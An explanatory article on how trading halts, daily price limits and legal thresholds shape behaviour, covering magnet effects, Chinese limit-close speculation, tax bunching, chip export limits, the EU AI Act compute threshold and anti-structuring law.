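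*Breaking news*, a 2026 study of E-mini futures, found that prices often overshot when they adjusted to news. It warns that simple, transparent halt rules can create bad incentives because they keep prices from adjusting to news immediately. Traders who rush to sell would cause overshooting, but so would traders who merely overreact.

### Evidence that prices slow down

The largest study against the magnet effect comes from Europe, where many exchanges use volatility interruptions. These briefly stop continuous trading in a share if the next trade would fall outside a set range around a reference price. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 of these interruptions on two major European venues. If traders were hurrying to beat the halt, they should have traded more, placed more aggressive orders and moved prices faster as the trigger came near.

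Clapham instead found that trading activity, aggressiveness and volatility all gradually fell as prices approached the trigger. Prices even turned back up before downside interruptions. The result was the same at different levels of high-frequency trading, so the fast programs in this sample neither created nor hid a magnet effect.

A magnet effect should be stronger when the exchange discloses its limits, because traders can't easily react to a limit they don't know. But the effect was absent for both public and secret limits. This weakens the argument for keeping limits secret, at least for short interruptions. Trading also slowed before limits that traders couldn't see, so the slowdown is poor evidence that halts calm traders in advance. Sharp price moves may simply lose momentum as they near the limit. In other cases, a single large order could have triggered the interruption without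 any build-up.

The four US halts of March 2020 tested a rule closer to China's. All four came at the 7% threshold, and the market's decline did not reach 13% on any of those days. The MWCB Working Group, which the exchanges and FINRA formed to study the halts, recorded their times to the second.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | down 9.5% |
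| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | down 5.2% |

On the first three days, much of the fall took place before the share market opened, with index futures dropping to their overnight limit of 5%. On 16 March the index passed the 7% line one second after the open, before the opening auctions for most of its shares had taken place. Some sellers may have rushed to trade at the open because they expected a halt, but prices adjusting to overnight news would look much the same.

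The index approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March, when it began to fall at around 10:45 a.m. and took more than two hours to get there. In the last minutes before the halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was similar to January's level for most types of security. This is evidence against a strong magnet effect, because a rush of sellers would probably have used up many of the offers to buy. But the evidence comes from only one afternoon, and the index fell further after trading resumed before it recovered.

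The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Its main evidence was that quoted prices fluctuated less after the reopenings, by about as much as on other days in that turbulent spring. Shares that hit a price band after reopening were also more often rising than falling. But volatility tends to subside after a violent move even without a halt, and the group had no comparison that could rule out this explanation.

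The group was also judging its members' own rule, since the exchanges wrote it and operate the halts. Its outside advisers came from large trading and investment firms, including BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley. The group recommended making the rule permanent without changes. These ties are a reason to give its recommendation less weight than its data, though they don't make the data wrong.

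Academics disagree more about March 2020. Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that the halts helped to stabilise markets, although they made trading conditions worse at first. Hui Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunctioning as the index neared the threshold, and that it probably would have been fine without the halts. If he is right, March 2020 offers only weak evidence that there was a harmful magnet effect or that the halts were needed.

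### Why the results differ

The length of the halt explains part of the disagreement. If a share typically moves 3% in a 240-minute trading day, as in China, and its moves are random, it typically moves 3% × √(*t*/240) in *t* minutes. That is about 0.4% for a five-minute interruption and 0.75% for a 15-minute halt. When China closed its market at 9:58 a.m., 212 minutes of trading remained, in which a share would typically move 2.8%, not counting any overnight move. A trader therefore has much less to fear from a brief European interruption than from losing a whole day. In the model of borrowed money, the effect likewise shrinks as less of the day remains.

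The length of the first halt alone can't explain why China and the US had such different experiences, because it was 15 minutes in both. The second threshold was two percentage points beyond the first in China, compared with six in the US. A Chinese trader who saw the market reopen 5% down had good reason to fear that it would soon close for the day.

The only US halt before 2020 fits this pattern. On 27 October 1997 trading stopped at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow Jones index was down 350 points, or 4.54%. Trading resumed at 3:06, and 24 minutes later the index reached the next threshold, 550 points down, which was about 2.6 percentage points below the first. This closed the market early. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004), cited by Jian and colleagues, studied the New York Stock Exchange that month and found trading consistent with a magnet effect.

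The market reached the second threshold on all three days when the gap between the two thresholds was under three points, and on none of the four days when it was six. This is limited evidence of a magnet effect, because a further fall of two points is much more likely than one of six, with or without such an effect.

The distance to a halt also has to be judged against how much the market normally moves. Chen argues that a threshold too tight for a volatile market is likely to backfire, and that China needed wider limits than the US. *Circuit breakers and market runs*, which models investors who may all need cash at once, starts from a similar concern that a badly chosen threshold could cause a run instead of stopping one. A fixed percentage limit becomes tighter as volatility rises. In the first three weeks of February 2020, the S&P 500 moved by an average of 0.7% a day, so a 7% fall was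 ten times the usual move. In March, the index closed down by more than 7% on three of the four halt days.

The model of borrowed money also points to a problem with using past prices to set a threshold. If the rule makes large falls more likely, price records from before the rule will understate how often the market will hit the limit, and the error is worst for tight thresholds. This is an example of Lucas's criticism of economic models.

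Another explanation is that inexperienced private investors panic and professionals do not. Wang and colleagues stress that private investors dominate the Chinese market, while Clapham's result comes from venues with substantial automated trading. But *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite of a magnet effect for daily limits on individual Chinese shares, so a high proportion of private investors is not enough to produce a magnet effect. It is also unnecessary in the model of borrowed money, where the traders who cut their holdings before the halt are the well-informed ones.

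Debt may matter more than experience. If the model is right, the effect should be strongest where many investors have bought shares with borrowed money and can't reduce their debts after trading stops. Testing this would require records of what individual traders owed and sold in the minutes before a halt. Sifat and Mohamad list the shortage of data on traders' behaviour near the threshold as one of the main obstacles in this field. Many early studies had only one price per day, so they couldn't measure whether trading sped up in the last few minutes.

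Traders can also adapt to halts. After the halt of 18 March 2020, shares in the S&P 500 reopened faster than after any of the previous three. The MWCB Working Group attributed this partly to experience, since firms had at first been unsure how different exchanges handled orders during a halt. But 18 March was also the only one of the four days on which every share had been trading normally before the halt, which made it easier to find a price.

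## Trading strategies built on a price limit

Some traders sell before a halt to avoid getting stuck behind the limit, but others have a reason to push the price to it. If people expect a share that closes at its daily maximum to rise further, a speculator can buy enough to push the price up to the limit, hold the shares overnight and sell at a profit in the morning. Unlike someone who stays just under a legal threshold, the speculator benefits from reaching the limit. The strategy doesn't require much speed, because the shares are held overnight.

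The most detailed evidence comes from China. In *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*, Ting Chen and colleagues (2017) examined trading accounts at the Shenzhen Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2015. Ordinary shares then had a 10% daily price limit, and a share that reached it could still fall back before the close.

### How an 8% rise becomes 10%

In the study's example, good news about a company justifies an 8% rise in its share price, from a close of 10 yuan to 10.80, but nobody knows the exact figure. Speculators keep buying until the share closes at the limit of 11.00. Other investors can't tell whether the price stopped there because the news was worth 10% or because the rule allowed no more. Some assume the rule held it back, and they offer more the next morning.

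The study found an average overnight gain of 2.44% after such closes. With that gain, this share would open at about 11.27, and a speculator who had paid an average of 10.90 would make 3.4% before costs. If the price later returned to 10.80, the person who bought at 11.27 would lose 4.2%.

This strategy works because the limit hides how much people were willing to pay. Without it, anyone who thought the share was worth 11.50 could have bid 11.50 that afternoon, and a close at 11.00 would suggest that few people thought so. Under a daily limit, the uncertainty lasts until the next day, whereas an auction normally follows a US trading pause within minutes.

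Investors had good reason to expect further gains after a share hit its upper limit. In *Statistical Properties and Pre-Hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits in the Chinese Stock Markets*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2015) found that 79.4% of closes at the upper limit between 2000 and 2011 were followed by a higher opening price the next day. The pattern was even stronger for new shares on ChiNext, Shenzhen's board for young companies. Under rules from 2013, these shares could rise by at most 44% on their first day. According to *The Impact of Regulation Regime Changes on ChiNext IPOs* (2022), the average new share hit that ceiling immediately and then kept rising for 15 to 20 trading days under the 10% daily limit, to about 240% above its offer price.

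Speculators make a close at the limit a less reliable sign that a share will keep rising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 10%, and that of the shares that reach it without speculators' help, half deserve a rise of 10% and half deserve 16%. The average is 13%, so a buyer who knows only that a share closed at the limit should pay about 2.7% more than the closing price the next morning. If speculators then push shares that deserve only 8% up to the limit, until these make up a third of all limit closes, the average drops to 11.3% and the justified overnight gain to 1.2%. If they make up 60%, the justified gain is zero. Buyers who understood this would pay less as the strategy spread, so it stays profitable only if enough buyers underestimate how often speculators cause limit closes.

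The speculators don't have to know one another or agree on a plan. When everyone can see that a share is up 8% with an hour of trading left, each speculator who expects others to push it to the limit has a reason to buy too, and their separate purchases may be enough to get it there. Limit closes also attract news coverage, which can bring in new buyers the next day. Chen and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of naive buyers, publicity and unplanned coordination among speculators.

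### What the Shenzhen accounts show

Ordinary shares in Shenzhen closed at the upper limit 21,005 times in the four years, or about 22 times per trading day. Chen and colleagues measured what happened to prices afterwards, including shares in Shanghai as well, for a total of 54,811 closes at the upper limit. They subtracted the average return of shares with a similar size and valuation so that a general rise in the market would not distort the results. The last column of the table adds up the returns they report for each period.

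| Rise on the day | Number of cases | Change by the next opening | Total change after 120 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% limit | 54,811 | +2.44% | −1.21% |
| 9% to 10% | 6,823 | −0.51% | −3.71% |
| 8% to 9% | 9,227 | −0.64% | −3.22% |

A trader who buys a share just below its price limit gains an average of 2.44% by the next morning if it closes at the limit, and loses an average of 0.51% if it closes slightly below. At those averages, she breaks even before costs if the share closes at the limit in about one of every six attempts. She could lose much more if the share falls well back before the close.

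The later fall in price is weaker evidence against the limit. Shares that closed at the limit ended up 1.2% below that close, relative to similar shares, but shares that stopped just short of it lost three times as much. Large price rises in these markets tended to reverse whether or not they reached the limit. Shares that closed at the limit differed mainly in their extra jump the next morning, which later reversed. Someone who bought at the average opening price that morning and held for 120 trading days finished about 3.6% behind similar shares.

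The account records show who bought and who sold. The study sorted individual investors into five groups by the average value of their shares in the previous year, and put institutions such as mutual funds in a sixth. Individuals in the top group held more than 10 million yuan in shares. On a typical day, they held about 44 of the roughly 4,000 accounts that traded a given share.

On days when a share closed at the upper limit, these large investors together bought 0.69% of its float (the shares available for trading), and the next day they sold 0.51%. They ordinarily traded about 0.44% of the float per day. They also bought and then sold around rises of 8% to 10% that did not reach the limit, but in much smaller amounts, which may reflect failed attempts to reach it. Investors with less than 5 million yuan sold on the day of the limit close and bought the next day.

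The study also tested whether prices later fell more when large investors had bought more. By the sum of its estimates, each 1% of the float that they bought on an ordinary day went with a return about 1.5 percentage points higher over the next 120 trading days. When the price closed at the limit, the same purchase went with a return about 1.8 points lower. When the price rose 8% to 10% but stopped short of the limit, the return was only 0.3 points lower. Large investors, who usually chose shares well, therefore bought shares at the limit that later did badly, and had sold most of them by the next evening.

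The strategy was profitable only at the upper limit, because other rules blocked it at the lower one. Prices opened another 1.13% down after a close at the lower limit, so a trader could in principle have pushed a share down to the limit and profited the next day. But that would have required selling borrowed shares, which was difficult and expensive in China. At the end of 2015, such sales in Shenzhen amounted to less than 0.005% of tradable shares. Large investors instead sold both on the day a share closed at the lower limit and on the next day.

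*Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017), a summary for a general audience, argues that this buying explains why prices speed up as they near the upper limit. The account data can't establish that, because they record each group's total purchases for a day, not when each purchase was made. Large investors might have pushed the price up to the limit, or they might have bought most of their shares after it got there. Wan and colleagues looked at prices within the day and found that price movements slowed before reaching limits, although their data end just before the Shenzhen study begins.

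### Shares that moved to a 5% limit

Large investors might have traded this way even without a limit, simply because they knew that other people chase rising shares. To test this, Chen and colleagues used 119 shares whose limit changed. China attaches the label ST, for "special treatment", to companies that report losses for two years in a row or whose net assets fall too low. At the time, the label cut the daily limit from 10% to 5%.

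This rule is useful because investors can see the label coming. Leshan Power reported another quarterly loss on 27 January 2014 and received the label on 31 March. For two months, investors knew that it would become an ST share but could still trade it under the 10% limit. The label then halved the limit while giving investors almost no new information about the company.

The study compared the 60 days before and after the change. Before the change, when one of these shares rose by more than 5% in a day, large investors bought 0.11% of the float that day and a little more the next. Afterwards, when a share closed at the new 5% limit, they bought 0.15% that day and sold 0.05% the next. The next day's opening price was also 1.6 percentage points higher than after the earlier rises of more than 5%.

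Delay alone could produce the higher opening price, because an 8% rise on good news could happen in one day under the old limit but took two under the new one. The large investors' switch from buying to selling on the second day is better evidence that the limit changed how they traded. Even so, they sold only a third of what they had just bought, compared with about three-quarters in ordinary shares, so the strategy seems to have been less common here or harder to carry out.

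After the change, prices also reversed by an additional 17.4 percentage points between the 11th and 120th trading days. Purchases of 0.15% of the float seem too small to explain this. The periods also overlap, because the 120 days after a rise in the earlier period run well past the date of the label. Some institutions are not allowed to hold ST shares and have to sell them around that date. Controlling for effects of this kind that depend on the number of days before or after the label hardly changed the study's results.

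Daily gains of more than 4% became more common under the tighter limit, which Chen and colleagues attribute to speculators. Delay could again be part of the reason, since news that raises a stock's value by 10% produces one such day under a 10% limit and two under a 5% limit.

If the study's interpretation is right, large investors adapted within 60 trading days of the new limit. This was fast compared with the years it can take to change a rule, but the same strategy was already in use on ordinary shares, and they only had to apply it at the 5% limit.

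### Buyers the next morning

Three members of the same team later studied a longer set of Shenzhen accounts, from 2005 to 2019. In *Daily Momentum and New Investors in an Emerging Stock Market*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked separately at accounts less than three months old with under 3 million yuan. The day after a share hit its upper limit, these new investors and other small investors were net buyers, while large investors and institutions were net sellers. This supports the idea that speculators exit by selling to inexperienced investors.

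It is less clear how much of the next-day gain depends on the limit. A portfolio that bought each day's strongest Chinese shares and bet against the weakest earned an average of 0.48% the next day. Without days on which shares hit a limit, the average fell to 0.13%. The limits may not explain all of the drop, because leaving out those days also removes the biggest price moves, which new investors are most likely to notice.

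Gao and colleagues found the same next-day pattern in six of seven emerging markets without price limits, but in only eight of fourteen with them. Inexperienced buyers may therefore be enough to keep prices rising for a day. A limit gives speculators a clear target and a visible event that attracts those buyers, but markets without limits can be vulnerable in a similar way.

### The queue at the limit price

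Buying a share at its upper limit can be difficult because buyers can't get ahead of one another by bidding more. Chinese exchanges match orders by price and then by time, so buyers at the limit form a queue and the earliest order gets the first shares. Wan and colleagues point out that a trader who buys at the limit just before the close and sells at the next opening has a high chance of a profit before costs. However, she has to get the shares first, and the queue may be longest for those with the best prospects.

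The limit thus replaces competition over price with competition over time. A program that sends its order a millisecond sooner could get shares that a slower trader doesn't, so traders have a clear incentive to automate. But neither study shows whether programs took part. The Shenzhen study has daily totals for groups of accounts, and Wan and colleagues used prices and orders recorded every three to five seconds, far too infrequently to reveal a race between programs. Large investors could have carried out the whole strategy by hand.

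### Wider limits since 2020

According to *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, Shanghai's first price limits were 1% and then 0.5%. The exchange had no limit from May 1992 until December 1996, when the 10% limit began.

On 24 August 2020, ChiNext widened its limit from 10% to 20% as part of a broader reform of how companies join the board, not specifically to stop speculators from pushing shares to the limit. Qi (2023), in *Effectiveness of price limits*, compared the six months before the change with the six months after. Before the change, shares that closed at the 10% limit rose a further 0.24% the next day, adjusted for movements in the ChiNext market, while afterwards shares that closed more than 10% up fell 0.76% the next day.

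This is what one would expect if the limit had created the gain. A 10% rise no longer hid how much more people would pay, and it no longer predicted a higher price the next day. But the second figure combines shares that rose by 11% or 15% with shares that closed at the new 20% limit, so it can't show whether speculators had moved to the new limit. The first half of 2020 was also unusual for the markets, which makes any comparison with later months uncertain.

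The next-day gain before the reform was already much smaller than the roughly 2.1% in the study of 2012 to 2015. Buyers may have learned to distrust limit closes, in which case the strategy was becoming less profitable without any change to the rule. The samples also differ, since Qi covered only ChiNext and left out shares with fewer than 100 days of trading. His figures therefore exclude the long runs of limit closes after a new listing.

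The wider limit affected falling prices more than rising ones. Shares fell another 3.37% the day after closing at the old lower limit, but only 0.68% the day after falling more than 10% under the new rule. The new rule let owners sell at a realistic price on the first day instead of having to wait. Qi compared how often large price moves occurred before and after the reform and found no evidence of a magnet effect.

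Some small shares soared once the fixed limit allowed larger daily moves. Less than three weeks after the change, the Shenzhen exchange suspended trading in three ChiNext companies, as Zhang reported for the *South China Morning Post*. One of them, the animal-breeding company Xinjiang Tianshan, had also been suspended earlier that month. The exchange's staff stepped in when they thought particular shares had risen too far.

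The 5% limit for ST shares on the main boards lasted longer. In July 2025, HKEX, which operates the Hong Kong exchange, told its members that the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges planned to raise it to 10% (*Proposal on Adjusting the Daily Price Limit for Risk Alert Stocks*, 2025). The two mainland exchanges published the final rules on 24 April 2026, according to Caixin's *下周一A股交易制度生变* (2026), and the new limit took effect on 6 July.

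The change came more than eight and a half years after Chen and colleagues published evidence that the 5% limit encouraged the behaviour it was supposed to restrain. In 2020, ChiNext took only ten weeks to put a new limit into use after announcing it. Changing a percentage is quick, and most of the delay came before the exchanges decided to act. There is no sign that the study prompted their decision. Caixin's *China Overhauls Stock Trading Rules to Boost Efficiency, Curb Speculation* (2026) gives the aims as more efficient pricing and a faster exit for poorly performing companies.

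The change affected more than 150 shares, according to *ST漲跌放寬、基金尾盤改集合競價、盤後交易範圍擴大等A股新規今上路 專家讚「修復歷史BUG」*, 陳's news report from the day it took effect. Analysts quoted in the report argued that the old 5% limit had trapped shareholders when a stock fell by the limit day after day with no buyers. They also warned that small investors could now lose twice as much in a day. ST shares on ChiNext and on Shanghai's technology board kept their 20% limit.

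A wider limit should give speculators fewer opportunities. Between 2012 and 2015, ST shares closed at their 5% upper limit on 7.9% of trading days, while ordinary shares closed at their 10% upper limit on 2.05%. Part of that gap may be because ST companies are struggling and their shares are more volatile. Speculators could also keep pushing shares to the new limit, as they did with ordinary shares, though a share would have to rise further before this was worthwhile.

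If the Shenzhen study is right, large investors should stop selling these shares the day after a 5% rise and start selling them after they close up 10%. The ST shares on ChiNext, whose limit did not change, could serve as a comparison group. But the exchanges also changed other rules on 6 July. All mainland shares can now trade at the closing price from 3:05 to 3:30 p.m., with the earliest orders filled first, so investors who failed to buy a share at its limit during the day get another chance. This could make the overnight strategy easier to carry out, even though the wider limit makes it harder. The 120-day reversals that Chen and colleagues measured can't be calculated for the new limit until about the end of 2026.

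## Staying under a threshold or moving out of its reach

The Shenzhen speculators made money when a share reached its limit. Most legal thresholds instead give actors a reason to avoid crossing them, because doing so brings a tax, a duty to report or a ban. An actor can avoid these consequences by stopping just short of the threshold. If many actors do so, the result is bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side. An actor can also move the activity to a venue, instrument or form that the limit does not cover, which is called displacement. Both responses are often legal.

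### How economists measure bunching

Bunching is unusually easy to see in tax records because they give exact incomes for a whole population. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) used the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Each tax bracket had its own rate, which applied to a person's entire income, so one extra rupee could raise the rate on all of it. Economists call this kind of jump a notch.

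A simpler notch adds a fixed charge above a threshold. Suppose everyone pays 10% tax, and anyone who earns more than 100,000 also pays a charge of 1,000. A person who earns exactly 100,000 keeps 90,000, while a person who earns 100,500 keeps only 89,450. Income has to reach 101,111 before the person keeps 90,000 again. Nobody who understands the rule should choose an income between 100,000 and 101,111, because earning exactly 100,000 would leave them with more money.

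Many people who would otherwise earn more than 101,111 also gain by stopping at the threshold, because they lose a little money but work less. How far this range extends depends on how readily people change their earnings when the reward for extra work changes, which economists express as an elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.2, people earn about 2% more if they keep 10% more of each extra unit of income, and the range in Kleven and Waseem's model ends at about 107,200. A person who would otherwise earn that much loses roughly 5,500 of take-home pay by stopping at 100,000 and values the saved effort at the same amount.

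Suppose that without the charge, each 1,000-wide slice of income near the threshold would contain 50 people. If everyone between 100,000 and 107,200 moves down, about 360 extra people appear at 100,000. An economist who has only the tax records can work backwards from that number. Dividing 360 by 50 gives 7.2 slices, so the person who moved furthest came from about 7,200 above the threshold. To estimate the 50, the economist fits a smooth curve to the counts on both sides of the threshold, leaving out the incomes near it, and uses the curve to fill in the gap.

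In real records, some people remain in the range where staying is plainly a mistake, perhaps because they don't know the rule or can't adjust their income. If 80% of the expected number are still there, only a fifth of people are responding, and the excess at the threshold will be about 72 instead of 360. Dividing 72 by 0.2 gives 360, the excess if everyone responded.

In Pakistan, about 90% of wage earners and 50 to 80% of the self-employed in such ranges did not respond. Without these obstacles, bunching would have been ten times larger for wage earners and two to five times larger for the self-employed. People who had filed a return before were less likely to make the mistake, which suggests they learned. A firm that runs a trading program has fewer obstacles, since it may only need to change one number in the code.

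An excess just below a threshold can also have other causes. For example, some people report round numbers, which Kleven and Waseem had to allow for in Pakistan. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, argue that one cannot tell from bunching alone how strongly people respond, because nobody observes how incomes would have been spread without the threshold. But the evidence that people in Pakistan were responding to the notches is strong, because the bunching disappeared when a 2008 reform let wage earners choose a tax schedule without the jumps.

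### China's definition of high-frequency trading

The Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing exchanges class an account's trading as high-frequency if its orders and cancellations reach 300 in one second or 20,000 in one day, according to Global Times' *China's stock exchanges ramp up scrutiny of program trading* (2025). The daily threshold is much stricter for an account that trades steadily. Chinese shares trade for four hours a day, so 20,000 a day averages about 1.4 per second. An account running at 300 per second would reach the daily threshold in 67 seconds.

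Exchanges can tighten a limit without changing its number by changing what it counts. Both numbers in the current rules, which took effect in July 2025, had already appeared in exchange notices from September 2023 (China Securities Journal, 2023). The earlier wording mentioned only orders, while the newer wording also counts cancellations. If the exchanges applied the earlier wording literally, an account that placed 200 orders and cancelled 150 of them within a second would have been under the limit in 2023 and over it in 2025.

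Huanqiu's *沪深交易所7月7日起对程序化交易实行实时监控* explains that high-frequency traders must file additional reports, face stricter treatment of abnormal trading and pay different fees. The reports include an account's maximum order rate and daily order count, according to *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The exchanges had not yet published the fees when the firm wrote its other guide, *CSRC's New Rules on Programme Trading in China*. Xinhua's *China to draw "red line" on algorithmic trading* (2024) had described plans to charge for heavy order traffic and cancellations to slow trading down. Without the fees, we can't calculate how much a firm saves by staying below the thresholds.

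There is little evidence of how firms responded. The number of high-frequency accounts fell by more than 20% in the first half of 2024, to just over 1,600, according to a timeline in Caixin Global's *Stock exchanges pledge equal treatment for Chinese, foreign high-frequency traders* (2024). The timeline, which Caixin Global labels as AI-generated, cites the China Securities Regulatory Commission for the figure.

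Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that firms now trade just below the threshold. Some may have closed accounts or slowed down far more than they had to. Others may have divided their orders among several accounts, since the thresholds apply to each account separately. The exchanges could test this by sorting accounts by their busiest second and checking for a cluster just under 300, but no such study seems to have been published.

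A cluster at 299 could still mean that the limit was working, since Huanqiu reports that the exchanges want to steer fast traders towards lower order rates, partly to protect their computer systems. But a firm that slowed to 299 would also avoid the additional reports if it stayed under the daily threshold.

### Chips designed to fit export limits

A trading firm can change its order rate in an afternoon, but a manufacturer has to design a product around a threshold. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives examples from taxation. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered rear seats. Indonesia's low tax on motorcycles led to a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. Each product kept much of what buyers wanted from a car while falling into the lower-taxed category.

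US limits on the export of AI chips to China have had a similar effect. The October 2022 rules covered chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second and perform 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Connection speed matters because developers run large AI jobs on many chips together, and slow connections slow down the whole group.

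Nvidia's A100 chip exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. By November 2022 the company was selling the A800, essentially the same chip with the connection slowed to 400. According to Tech Monitor, Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed it. Nvidia also said production had started in the third quarter, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China*, so it may have begun before the government announced the rules. Nvidia later made the H800 by cutting the connection speed of the more powerful H100 by about half, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800*.

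Nvidia adapted to the limit deliberately and openly. Chinese customers got chips with slower connections than those sold elsewhere, but the limit did not reduce each chip's computing power, as Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* points out.

In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* explains that the government kept a limit of 4,800 on "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. This is the old threshold in another form, since 600 × 8 = 4,800. The government also added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area, to stop designers from linking many small chips that each stayed under 4,800.

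An example with invented numbers shows why a ratio helps. A chip with a score of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres is over the score limit. If the designer splits it into four equal chips, each scores 1,500 and passes. But each has an area of only 200 square millimetres, so its density (score divided by area) is still 7.5, and splitting doesn't help it pass a density test.

After the revision stopped sales of the A800 and H800, Nvidia responded with the H20, L20 and L2. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described them as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. One of them was more than 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which means running a trained AI model. Inference often depends on how fast a chip can read from its memory, and neither threshold covered that. Nvidia could see from the revision which features it could still improve.

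According to a Wccftech headline, the US government had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China by 2026, but the company expected no revenue there. The H200 succeeded the H100, which the 2022 rules had blocked. Officials decided to allow the H200, so Nvidia did not have to redesign it to get under a threshold.

### Training compute in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places additional duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). Developers can estimate this total before training starts, when there is not yet a model whose abilities they can test.

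A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each adjustable number in the model and each fragment of text it is trained on. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers and 15 trillion fragments of text therefore needs

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

operations, just under the threshold.

A developer might keep a model below the threshold to avoid the additional duties. But models below the threshold can also become more capable for other reasons. Suppose better training methods halve the computation needed each year to reach a given level of ability. A model that needs 4 × 10^25 operations today will need 5 × 10^24 in three years, half the threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by using more computation on each question, after training is over. In these cases the threshold becomes a poorer guide to capability even though no one has tried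 to avoid it.

An outsider can't tell from a single model trained with just under 10^25 operations whether its developer deliberately stayed below the threshold or simply had better methods. Data from many models could help distinguish the two. Avoidance would produce an excess of models just below the threshold and a gap just above it, while better methods would raise capability at every level of computation. But few organisations train models on this scale, so economists would have very little data to fit a curve to.

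The two problems need different remedies. If methods have improved, a lower threshold can restore the old level of protection. The Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and the text on ai-act-law.eu gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. But if developers are deliberately staying under the threshold, they can stay under a lower one too.

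According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act also lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, however little computation its training used. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This gives developers less reason to stop deliberately just below 10^25, but the Commission can act only after someone has noticed the model and assessed it.

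### Trading elsewhere during a halt

If one exchange halts a share while others keep trading it, sellers could move to those exchanges and the price could keep falling. Traders may also move before a halt. In the second part of Subrahmanyam's 1994 model, a halt stops both a main market and a smaller satellite market. As traders switch to the satellite, price swings and the ease of trading both increase there and decrease on the main market.

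Europe is a good place to look for displacement because its exchanges do not all stop together. Each UK exchange, for example, generally sets its own thresholds, according to *Catching a falling knife* from the FCA, the country's financial regulator. Clapham, Gomber and Panz (2017) examined 2,337 volatility interruptions on Deutsche Börse, the main German exchange, in *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?* and followed trading in the same shares on venues that stayed open.

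Trading on the other venues fell significantly during the interruptions. The main exchange's share of trading rose sharply, and the study found no evidence that volatility spread. Clapham and colleagues explain that traders elsewhere rely on the main exchange's price to judge what a stock is worth, and find rebalancing their holdings too expensive without it. They conclude that exchanges don't need to coordinate their interruptions because traders stop on their own.

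*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (2020), a working paper from the EU's markets regulator, examined trading halts between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 shares and other instruments. It found that price swings were significantly smaller after halts, though the gap between buying and selling prices widened. It also found that an exchange that stayed open during a halt on the main market experienced a "hidden" circuit breaker.

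These results are good evidence against displacement during ordinary halts, but they may not apply to long ones. A trader who can wait a few minutes for the main exchange to reopen has little reason to accept a bad price elsewhere, but might accept one if the halt lasted all day.

Displacement is also easier if the alternative doesn't depend on the place the limit covers. Slemrod gives the example of Massachusetts, which taxes alcohol heavily, and neighboring New Hampshire, which taxes it lightly. A bottle from New Hampshire is just as good as one bought at home, so the trip is worthwhile for anyone who lives close enough. A share price on a small exchange, however, is much less useful when the main exchange is shut.

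US trading pauses apply on every exchange, so traders can't avoid them by changing venue, but they can still trade related shares. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, a study of the single-share pauses that US exchanges introduced in 2010, found effects on related shares that had not been halted. It examined whether arbitrage, or trading on price differences between similar shares, was the cause.

People can also change the form of an activity. Pakistan taxed wage earners much less than the self-employed, and it counted people as self-employed if more than half of their income came from self-employment. Kleven and Waseem found more people than expected just below that threshold, which is strong evidence that some had shifted income from one category to the other.

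### Rules against evasion

Lawmakers can keep a precise threshold and also ban deliberate attempts to evade it. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. A customer with $18,000 could avoid the report by making two deposits of $9,000, so federal law makes it a crime to split a transaction to evade reporting. Counsel Stack's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* contains the text of the law.

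Courts and lawmakers have disagreed about what prosecutors must prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf paid part of a casino debt with cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank. A jury convicted him after the judge said prosecutors had to prove that he knew about the reports and tried to evade them, but not that he knew this was illegal. In 1994 the US Supreme Court ruled in his favour because the statute punished only people who broke it "willfully", which the court took to mean knowing that they were breaking the law.

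Congress removed that requirement later the same year. For offences since 23 September 1994, prosecutors have to prove only that the person acted to evade the report, according to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033. Structuring*. This is easier to prove, but prosecutors still have to show why the person acted.

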